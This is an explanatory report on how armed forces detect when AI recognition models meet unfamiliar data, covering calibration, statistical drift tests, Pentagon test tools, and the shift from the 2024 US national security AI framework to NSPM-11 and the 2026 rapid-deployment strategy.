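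Other armies may be able to reuse Ukraine's methods more easily than its images. They could adopt the labelling rules, the separate test set with disguised vehicles, and the practice of sending new footage to developers every day. But the Ukrainian system depends on video from thousands of crews who fly over the enemy daily. An army in the first week of a different war would not have this footage, and its opponent would have had years to study which disguises worked in Ukraine.

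## An Air Force missile detector that was confident and wrong: how a mismatch is detected

A model's confidence does not always drop when it starts to fail in unfamiliar conditions, so an army cannot rely on low confidence as a warning. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time and confident about 90% of the time.

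Defense One reported the remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well when the sensor viewed the scene at an oblique angle and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. It failed when it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The usual remedy is to collect more data, but Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

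Simpson did not name the program or say how many images the test used. Even if it used only 20, sampling error would put the program's accuracy between roughly 11% and 47%, still far below 90%. The 90% could mean either the program's average confidence or the share of answers about which it was confident. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

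### Calibration and its limits

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, as *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) explains. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct, and confidence should match accuracy in this way at every other level.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, a procedure that the tutorial *Confidence Calibration Series Part 1* describes, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, then

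expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, while the other 400 have 70% and 65%. The error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 percentage points. If the missile program gave every answer a confidence of 90%, its error on the overhead images was 65 points.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and is right 70% of the time, has an error of zero. Evaluators also need correct labels to calculate the error, so the result applies only to the conditions in which they collected those labels.

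Confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images because of the way most classifiers calculate it. The network produces a score z for each category it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in category i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + ...).

If a detector scores an image 4 for "missile", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "building", softmax converts those scores into a confidence of about 94% in "missile". A second image that resembles none of the three might score 1, −2 and −3. The confidence in "missile" would still be about 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. High confidence means that one known category fits better than the others, but that category may still fit poorly.

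*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), gives a simple rule for acting on confidence. If a robot's detector is at least 50% confident that it has found a friendly truck, the robot marks the truck on a map. Below 50%, the robot marks an unknown vehicle or moves to get a better view. In preliminary results from Heim's team, uncertainty rose when objects overlapped or blocked one another, and errors were more common when uncertainty was higher. The rule could therefore help with difficult views of familiar objects, but it would have accepted most of the missile detector's wrong answers.

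The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) calls measured uncertainty essential for Air Force systems and considers conformal inference promising. Evaluators using this method run the model on, say, 1,000 labelled images and find the cut-off that the correct category's score exceeds in 90% of them. In use, the model lists every category that scores above the cut-off, so it may list several for a doubtful image. The list will include the correct category about 90% of the time, provided that the new images come from the same distribution as the 1,000, which they do not when the sensor and angle change.

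### Comparing a batch of new images with old ones

Two-sample tests compare a batch of new data with a reference batch, usually from the training data, and need no labels. They measure the difference between the two batches and estimate how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. Raw pixels are awkward to compare, so engineers usually pass each image through a trained network and compare the features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final answer.

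The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one feature at a time. Suppose the feature is average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 100 desert images and 100 new ones. At each level of brightness, the test compares the share of images in each batch that are darker, and it keeps the largest gap. If 80% of the desert images but only 45% of the new ones are darker than 0.6, and no other level gives a larger gap, the result is 0.35. For batches of n and m images from the same distribution, the gap exceeds

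1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

only about 5% of the time. For two batches of 100 this limit is 0.19, so the test raises an alarm. With only 16 new images the limit would be 0.37, and the test would miss the same gap. With 10,000 images in each batch it would be 0.02, and the test would flag changes in brightness too small to matter.

If a network produces 128 features, testing each at the 5% level would flag about six per batch even if nothing had changed. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes false alarms rarer but also makes small changes harder to detect.

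DataEval, an open-source software package that the Pentagon supports, offers several alternatives. The table draws on DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to its methods.

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap between two cumulative curves, one feature at a time | Changes in rare, extreme values |
| Cramér–von Mises | Sum of the squared gaps over the whole curve, one feature at a time | Changes only in how features relate to each other |
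| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity within each batch compared with similarity between them, using all features | Slow on large batches |
| Domain classifier | How well a newly trained model can tell old images from new | Several models to train for every check |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from each new image to the closest reference images | Less informative when there are very many features |

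For maximum mean discrepancy, the software pools the two batches, splits the pool at random many times, and measures the discrepancy for each split. It raises an alarm if the discrepancy between the original batches is larger than for nearly all the random splits.

DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* uses four tests to compare 5,717 ordinary photographs with 5,823 others from the same collection, and none finds a difference. When the tutorial adds random noise to the second set, all four detect it. The tutorial then adds noise only to the last 60% of the set and splits the set into five chunks. The tests find no change in the first two chunks and detect one in the last three, which in use would help staff identify when a camera began to fail. This is an easy case, because the noise is strong and each chunk has over 1,000 images. Even so, the domain classifier came close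 to a false alarm, scoring 0.63 on a clean chunk against a limit of 0.65.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used a more realistic change. They trained three networks on one public collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, which differed in geography and in how the images had been taken. On one of these, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, a small network, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for ViT-B/16, a larger one. The statistical tests generally detected the change more often as batches grew from 16 to 64 images. One version of the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16, while some others did poorly. Which tests did best depended on the network and the collection. The published detection rates cover only batches that had changed, so they don't measure false alarms.

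Even a correct alarm shows only that the images have changed, and the change may not affect accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers commonly track such changes as a substitute for accuracy, although the two are only weakly correlated. Engineers can ignore harmless changes, such as slightly different lighting, by testing whether the model's uncertainty has risen across a batch of images. But DataEval's guide warns that this test misses cases in which a model is confident and wrong, as the missile detector was.

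### Scoring one image at a time

Batch tests cannot identify which images are unfamiliar, and they may miss a few unfamiliar images in a large batch. Out-of-distribution detection therefore scores each image separately. The simplest methods score an image by its softmax confidence or its highest raw score. In the softmax example, the two images had the same confidence, but their highest raw scores were 4 and 1, so the raw score would have distinguished them.

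Other methods measure how far a new image is from known examples. The Mahalanobis method averages the features of each category in the training data and measures the new image's distance from the closest average, dividing the distance in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. If a feature averages 10 for howitzers with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the most similar individual images in a reference set, so it works better for a category that has several typical appearances. Engineers can update it by adding images to the set.

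Reconstruction methods train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. The autoencoder tends to rebuild an unfamiliar image badly, and the errors show which part is unusual. The method is therefore good at finding a cracked lens or a corrupted strip of pixels, but weaker at finding a new type of vehicle that the autoencoder can rebuild from familiar parts.

All of these methods need a cut-off. If engineers set it at the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary images, the system will flag 5% of ordinary images.

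Almansour and Tonguz tested six single-image methods on ResNet-18. Their main measure was the chance that a method would rate a random image from the new collection as more unfamiliar than a random image from the original one, where guessing would give 50%. The methods scored between 71% and 77%. Mahalanobis scored highest, and the raw score did no better than softmax confidence. With the cut-off set to classify 95% of one group correctly, each method misclassified at least 83% of the other.

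These results may matter less in use than they suggest, because ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the new images correctly. Flagging every new image would have sent mostly correct answers for review. An operator mainly needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the study did not measure how well that could be done.

Single-image scores also miss some failures. A good decoy is designed to look familiar, so its score may not reveal a problem. Hodge and colleagues note that a model can fail to learn a traffic sign that appears in its training data because of how the developers set up the training. A method that compares new images with the training data would then treat the sign as familiar, even though the model had not learned it.

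A much simpler check might have worked for the missile program. The testers knew they had changed the sensor and the viewing angle. Software could have compared both with a list of the conditions in the training data and withheld the program's answers if either was not on the list, as Shaya proposed for radar images. Such a check works only for conditions that someone records, such as the angle, the camera model or the date.

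### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since a change in the data may be harmless, engineers also try to estimate accuracy itself. Importance weighting starts from old images with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the new data. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x).

The earlier model was right 80% of the time in clear weather and 30% in snow. Suppose the old test set has 950 clear images and 50 with snow, and 60% of the new images show snow. Each old snow image gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and each old clear image gets 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42. The weighted accuracy is 50%, which is the model's true accuracy in the new mix.

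The estimate depends heavily on those 50 snow images. If the model had happened to get three more of them right, the estimate would have been 3.6 percentage points higher. If the old set had no snow images, the weight would be infinite and there would be no images to apply it to. The missile program was probably in that position, since its developers apparently had few or no overhead images.

A second approach uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. On old data, where accuracy is known, engineers find the confidence cut-off at which the share of answers above it equals the accuracy. The share of new answers above the same cut-off is the estimate. This can work when confidence falls along with accuracy. For the missile program, it could have given an estimate near 90%.

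A third approach, optimal transport, pairs new inputs with old ones so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. It assumes that both inputs in a pair have the same correct answer. That assumption suits a fault in a sensor or data feed, which changes the recorded data but not the object.

Leest and colleagues showed how much the accuracy of a performance estimate depends on choosing the right assumption. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would leave. In one scenario, more customers really had become inactive. In another, a failed database join wrongly set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. Both lowered recorded activity, but only the first made customers more likely to leave. The table gives the average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of departing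 customers the model identified.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, each method did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. An intelligence service faces the same ambiguity when radio intercepts from a district fall, since a unit may have left or a receiver may have failed. Leest and colleagues recommend recording faults at each step of the data's path, so that engineers can recreate them on old data with known answers.

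### Estimating how common each category has become

Under label shift, engineers need to know how often each category now occurs. DataEval can compare category counts in two datasets, but only if the new data is labeled. Without labels, engineers can estimate the frequencies from the model's answers, corrected for its known error rates.

Take the earlier detector that finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. If the unknown base rate is b, then

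share flagged = 0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b),

which gives

b = (share flagged − 0.05) / 0.85.

If the detector flags 585 of 10,000 objects, or almost 6%, the estimated base rate is only 1%. With more categories, engineers measure how often the model mistakes each one for every other, then solve a set of equations to estimate each category's base rate.

The correction assumes the error rates stay the same. If false flags rose from 5% to 5.5% in a new place, the detector would flag about 635 objects and the estimate would be 1.6%. Engineers might then report a growing enemy force when only the background had changed.

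Even when the new frequencies are known exactly, correcting for them can leave a system answering fewer cases. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied selective prediction, in which a system answers only when a reliability score is high enough. In one experiment, the system sorted requests to a virtual assistant, some of which belonged to no known category. When such requests rose to 30% of the total, the system's precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the exact new frequencies raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%, below the study's usual target of 90%.

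### What monitors of inputs cannot detect

All of these methods use only the new inputs and what a model computes from them. In pure concept shift, only the correct answers change, so the distributions of features, confidence scores and predicted categories stay the same. An alarm based on them will go off as often as it did before the shift, so it cannot detect the change, even with more images or a better network.

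If aid agencies move into former militia compounds that look unchanged from above, every image monitor will report normal conditions. Importance weighting will estimate that accuracy is unchanged, because every weight is 1. In practice, the images might change slightly, for example if the agencies park white vehicles in the yard, and a monitor might detect that. But it would show only that the images were unfamiliar, and an analyst would still have to find out who was in the compounds. Monitoring images also doesn't help with an outdated target record like the one for the school in Minab.

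### Labelling a small sample in use

To detect concept shift, someone has to find the correct answers for a sample of the cases the system handles. The sample should be random, because if analysts check only the objects a detector flagged, they can measure its false alarms but not the targets it missed.

Priye and colleagues tested how quickly such a sample reveals a small change. To imitate concept shift, they left the assistant's requests unchanged and turned a fraction of its confident correct answers into errors. A monitor with labels for 5% of the traffic checked two signals at 40 points in each run. When the change affected 2.5% of outcomes, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

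The 11.3% is almost certainly the share of simulated runs in which the monitor raised an alarm within that limit, not the share of wrong answers it caught. The experiment ran five models 30 times each, and 17 of those 150 runs is 11.3%. In the other runs, the system would have kept giving the new wrong answers without a warning.

The low figure is easy to explain if each probe was one request. The monitor would then have had labels for about 100 of the 2,000 requests, and a 2.5% shift would have added only two or three errors among them, which could easily happen by chance. The monitor also needed a strict limit at every checkpoint, because each of the 40 checks could raise a false alarm.

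Detecting a small rise in a system's error rate takes many labelled cases. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. Analysts would need about 540 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a single check, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they label 5% of the cases the system handles, it will have handled almost 11,000 by then.

Large drops in accuracy can be detected with far fewer labelled images than small ones. If the missile detector was normally right 95% of the time (a figure assumed for illustration), ten labelled images would have been enough to detect its fall to 25%. An alarm set to go off at four or more errors in ten would catch that fall in more than 99% of cases, and would go off about once in 1,000 checks when accuracy had not fallen. Even a unit with few analysts can therefore check for a failure this large.

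### Obstacles in security use

The correct answers needed to check a model's output often arrive late or never. Leest and colleagues give civilian examples such as loans, which may default months after the lending decision. Armed forces may have to wait for a patrol, a prisoner or a later satellite image to confirm what an object was, and they may never check an object that the software classified as a rock. A second analyst can label the same image sooner, but both the analyst and the model may be wrong if the image is too poor to show what the object is.

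A drone under jamming may be unable to send images to anyone, but it can run some monitors itself. In tests by Almansour and Tonguz, single-image methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, not counting the recognition model, though on a type of processor common in data centres. Batch tests also have to wait for a full batch. At 30 frames a second, 64 frames take about two seconds to collect, but the tests assume independent images, and neighbouring frames are not independent. If the software takes one frame every ten seconds instead, the wait is almost 11 minutes, longer than many attack drones need to reach a target.

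Disconnected devices can do better when they can measure the correct answer themselves. *LiLib* (2026) describes a drone that predicts how much its radio signal will weaken on the way to the ground, then compares each prediction with the actual signal. The drone raises an alarm if its average error over the last 20 measurements exceeds 4.5 decibels, a threshold that assumes a typical random variation of 3 decibels. Over the next 20 measurements, it tries all its stored models and switches to the best one if that model's average error is below 3.5 decibels. Otherwise, it starts a new model from the best one's settings. Four models take only 480 bytes, so one drone can send them to another. A missile recogniser can't use this method because a camera doesn't measure whether an object is a missile.

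Frequent checks also produce many false alarms. A monitor that checks a batch every ten minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will raise one or two false alarms a day. A fleet of 100 drones flying all day would raise about 144 a day, and operators may learn to ignore them. Raising the limits reduces this number but delays real warnings. One of DataEval's tests treats any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75, to avoid flagging trivial differences in large batches.

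A monitor that uses only desert images as its reference data will raise alarms throughout a winter campaign, even if the developers have since trained the model on snow. If the buyer of a commercial model cannot see its training data, the reference data has to come from the buyer's own successful tests.

### The Pentagon's tools and the SEI's research

DataEval is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) funds. MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* describes JATIC as a suite of software tools that work together to test AI models. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* says DataEval also finds duplicate images and correlations that could teach a model shortcuts, such as the link between vehicles and grass in the MSTAR radar images. Another tool in the suite,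 the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters images in realistic ways, so evaluators can test a model under conditions they have not photographed.

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also lists a program that looks for wrong labels and RAVEN, a testing platform for organisations with no AI infrastructure of their own. RAVEN can run on local machines, which should help units that cannot upload secret images to a commercial cloud.

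DataEval reuses code from Alibi-Detect, according to a copy of its package description on Socket. Alibi-Detect is one of the three libraries that Almansour and Tonguz tested, so their results give some indication of how DataEval's batch tests would perform on aerial images. DataEval is designed for computer vision, so an agency that uses language models would need to use other tools or supply suitable text features.

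These tools make monitoring easier, but they are not evidence that armed forces monitor the systems they use. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) still listed as an open question how to equip fielded systems for continuous monitoring. There appears to be no public count of the systems that now run such monitors.

The SEI, which the Pentagon funds, has built tools for choosing monitors and explaining failures. Its *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* blog describes Portend, an open-source tool that simulates drift in a dataset and helps developers choose measures to detect it. A team could use it before deployment to check whether its alarm would respond to fog, for example, but only as the tool simulates it. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* describes AIR, a free tool the institute has released that tests whether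 a pattern in the data causes a model's unreliable results.

### What to do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what to do immediately after an alarm, how to judge its importance and how to fix its cause. The quickest action is to make the system abstain, either on the unfamiliar images or on all images. In the experiment by Priye and colleagues, when 5% of outcomes had changed, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system then answered only about half the requests. When 10% had changed, it abstained on every request. Abstaining is acceptable for a tool that sorts archive photographs, but a missile-warning system that stops answering may leave people unprotected, so it needs a backup, such as another sensor or an older method.

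A system that hands cases to people needs enough analysts to review them. If it handles 10,000 images a day and passes on 5%, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each needs about four hours. If a move to a new front raises the share to 50%, the review takes almost 42 hours of analysts' time a day. A staffing plan based on normal conditions would fail when analysts were most needed. Analysts also need other information about the scene, because an image that is hard for the software may be hard for a person too.

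Before retraining a model, engineers should find out whether the world has changed or the data is being recorded differently. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that supplies temperatures in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. Engineers should repair the module, because a model retrained on the faulty readings could come to depend on the error and would then fail when someone fixed it.

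If the conditions really have changed, retraining needs correctly labelled examples from the new conditions. The missile program's confident answers could not have served as labels, since about three in four of its answers were wrong. Engineers also have to test the retrained model. Priye and colleagues calculate that if a system's true precision is 95%, evaluators need 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of confirming that it is at least 90%. To confirm this separately for each of 50 categories, they need 450 answers per category, or 13,407 per category if the true precision is only 91%. Once the model passes, engineers have to add the new images to the monitor's reference data, or the monitor will keep raising alarms about conditions that the model can now handle.

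## Government rules on data and testing: the US framework of 2024 and its replacement in 2026

The Pentagon has tools such as DataEval for detecting mismatches, but whether an office uses them depends partly on its rules. In October 2024 the US government told its national security agencies to examine the data behind their riskiest AI systems and test those systems in realistic conditions. In June 2026 President Trump replaced these rules with a shorter memorandum that still requires testing but has no clause on training data. More detailed policies on governance and testing were due by early October, but none appears to be public.

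### What the 2024 framework required

The White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* alongside National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), President Biden's directive on AI. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, the legal category for computer systems used in intelligence, military command and similar work. Its strictest rules covered "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action.

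Before using such a system, an agency had to assess the quality of the data used in its design, training, testing and operation, and whether those data suited the system's purpose. The agency also had to document at least five points. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which an agency buys a commercial model to translate intercepted radio calls in a regional dialect.

| What the agency had to document | What it would need to find out about the translation model |
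|---|---|
| General provenance and quality of the data, for commercial models | Where the supplier got its recordings, and who transcribed them |
| Relevance to the task | Whether podcasts and phone calls are useful training for radio traffic |
| Whether the data cover the range of real-world inputs | How much of the dialect they include, and how much with static or code words |
| Reliability of the source | Whether someone could have planted false transcripts |
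| How it would measure and limit errors | Which mistakes count, on which recordings, and how many are acceptable |

The point about real-world inputs is a check of representativeness. The framework used that word only once, where it required department heads to adopt policies for evaluating training data "in the context of expected AI use cases".

None of the five points concerned the age of the data. An official filling in such a form could have called the target database behind the Minab strike a reliable source without noticing that the school's entry was out of date. The general duty to assess data quality might have prompted someone to check, but it did not mention old records.

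The agency then had to test the system "sufficiently in a realistic context" to confirm that it would work as intended. If the tests did not confirm this, the agency "should not use" the system. After deployment, staff had to keep monitoring and testing the system and periodically review whether its context had changed. These reviews could catch concept shift, which input monitoring cannot detect.

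The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. That directive, last revised in 2023, calls for realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. But it has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The framework's five points on data therefore did not apply to the software that recognises targets for an autonomous missile, where a mismatch could do more harm than in most of the uses on the high-impact list. The framework did prohibit agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and trained people oversaw it.

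### "To the extent practicable", withheld data and waivers

The duties to assess data quality and to document the five points applied only "to the extent practicable". Some qualifier was unavoidable, since nobody can trace the origin of every sentence in a training set of trillions of words. But the framework did not define what was practicable or name anyone to judge it, so an office short of time could have relied only on the supplier's marketing material. The duty to test in a realistic context had no such qualifier, although the word "sufficiently" left room for judgement.

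If a supplier withheld its data, the agency had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" instead. This let agencies buy closed commercial models, which was probably its purpose, but a general description might not help much. A supplier of the translation model might state that it had trained on public recordings in more than 100 languages, which would not show whether the dialect was among them. If the supplier refused to say more, the agency could accept the description as sufficient, choose another product or seek a waiver. It could also test the model on its own intercepted calls without access to the training data.

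Each agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to consult civil liberties officials or other relevant staff and explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously damage national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An urgent deployment might well meet the last condition. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

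The framework also called for an evaluation, again "to the extent practicable", by reviewers who had not taken part in developing the system. The Chief AI Officer could be one of these reviewers, but was not independent of the agency that wanted the system. The officer could also waive the rules for that system and, under another clause, was responsible for removing barriers to AI use.

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following these practices. The practices were then in force for a little over 13 months before President Trump rescinded them.

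### How NSPM-11 compares

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was written to carry out a section of NSM-25, so it is evidently part of that guidance.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Assess quality and fitness for purpose; document five points | No requirement |
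| Data a supplier withholds | Obtain a sufficient description | No requirement |
| Intended use | State the purpose and show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives | Choose AI "optimized for" its intended use |
| Robustness | Evaluate training data for it | Systems must be robust, "including outside intended operating conditions" |
| Testing before use | In a realistic context | "Rigorous", using standard methods still to be written |
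| Independent evaluation | Where practicable | No requirement |
| Systems covered by these duties | High-impact uses | All AI that the agencies adopt |

The 2026 replacement weakened the rules on data the most. NSPM-11 mentions data pipelines and labelling only in its definition of the "AI technology stack". It also orders agencies to start sharing data and models with one another, which could help, for instance if an agency with recordings of a rare dialect lent them to another as test data. But nobody has to find out what data a commercial model was trained on.

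The new text is in one way more demanding about robustness, which it defines as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, even ones the system was not meant for. An evaluator could take this as a reason to test for distribution shift. But the memorandum does not set the level, so even the poor scores of Shaya's radar networks on new scenes could meet the definition. An evaluator would still have to decide which unfamiliar conditions to test and what score is good enough.

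NSPM-11 also drops the word "realistic". It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which can include those of a test range in good weather. The standard methods could close this gap by requiring test conditions to match those of use.

Two other changes should make test results more useful. Common testing methods would let agencies compare results, whereas the 2024 framework left departments to set their own standards for evaluation. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters because a test result applies only to the version tested.

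### What has appeared since June

The main documents were due 90 and 120 days after the signing, on 3 September and 3 October. The revised directive on autonomous weapons was due by the earlier date. It was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). As of early December, no new version appears to be public, although the Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions.

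A policy for governing AI in national security systems was also due on 3 September from the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the committee's structure. The policy could bring back much of what the 2024 framework required. Under NSPM-11, it is meant to be as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 rules for ordinary federal systems. Those rules still require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and to assess whether its data suit the purpose. When an agency cannot see a supplier's data or model, it has to test the product in other ways, such as sending it queries and examining the answers.

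The standard testing methods were due on 3 October for review by the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. They are to be published afterwards, "where appropriate". The officials responsible may therefore have met the deadline without releasing anything, and some of the methods may stay classified. Until these documents are public, outsiders cannot tell which rules on data and testing now apply to a particular system, beyond each agency's older policies.

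### Thirty days to deploy a model

The rules on testing also compete with orders to deploy models faster. In January 2026, five months before NSPM-11, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). It directs CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange with suppliers that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

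Thirty days can be enough for some tests if the office already has labelled examples. At 450 labelled answers per category, the figure Priye and colleagues calculated, 50 categories require 22,500. One analyst labelling them at 30 seconds each would need almost five working weeks. The office could reuse most of the labels for the next model, which software might then score in hours. A field trial with soldiers takes much longer to organise and is hard to repeat every month. However, suppliers who learn what is in a reused test set can tune their models to pass it.

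The strategy lists test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. This power is much broader than the waiver power in the 2024 framework, which applied to one system at a time and required a written risk assessment. The strategy mentions no such condition for the board.

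The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO, which oversees the responsible use of AI, has reported to the same official since August 2025 and reported to the deputy secretary before that, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A CDAO employee who objected to a waiver would therefore be challenging a decision by a board that the employee's own chief had established.

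The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out. The board cannot waive this requirement, because it is set by an act of Congress. If the framework covers data and operating conditions, it could outlast either president's memorandum.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to check test results. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge, independently of the armed services, whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors. He described the lost functions as redundant and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The services have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisations that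 want the equipment. The law still requires operational tests of major weapons before full production, so the cut mainly reduces how closely the office can examine each test.

### What the auditors found

In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. Some of the projects involved target recognition or seeing through camouflage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The auditors measured the projects against the Pentagon's 2021 Responsible AI policy, not the White House framework.

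Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. Four also said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles of the Pentagon's policy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten projects are under 3% of the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO did not choose them at random, so the results cannot show how common these gaps are.

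According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force replied that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps replied that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks. The right to see a supplier's data, or at least a useful description of it, depends on the contract. Another audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, so that officials do not have to negotiate such terms from scratch.

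CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help these projects, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports the same figure in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The working council through which the services share methods did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

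The survey ran from June to August 2025, when the 2024 framework was still in force. Some of the ten projects may not have counted as high-impact under it, so their answers do not prove that anyone broke its rules. The answers still suggest that restoring the framework would achieve little without more staff and better access to suppliers' data.

### The case for speed and the case against it

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while rivals kept developing their own. The January strategy goes further and tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for giving operators AI early and collecting their feedback "within days not years". Some evidence supports this approach. Maven's team learned that its flickering markings were useless only after analysts in Somalia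 had tried them, and Ukrainian developers depend on new footage from the front.

Delay also does harm if new models are usually better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's current model makes errors in 12% of 10,000 translated reports a month. Nine updates in ten cut the rate to 8%, which means 400 fewer errors, and the tenth doubles it to 24%, which means 1,200 more. Installing each update immediately would prevent an average of 240 errors in the first month (0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 1,200). On these numbers, quick deployment is the better choice for a tool that sorts reports, provided people notice when it gets worse.

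The calculation assumes that every error is equally bad and can be undone. Errors in a strike vary in severity and cannot be undone, and a bad update could concentrate its errors in one dialect or one kind of building. The 2024 framework addressed this by reserving its strictest rules for high-impact uses, though it left out autonomous weapons. The January strategy and NSPM-11 set general expectations for all AI and don't single out uses in which an error cannot be reversed.

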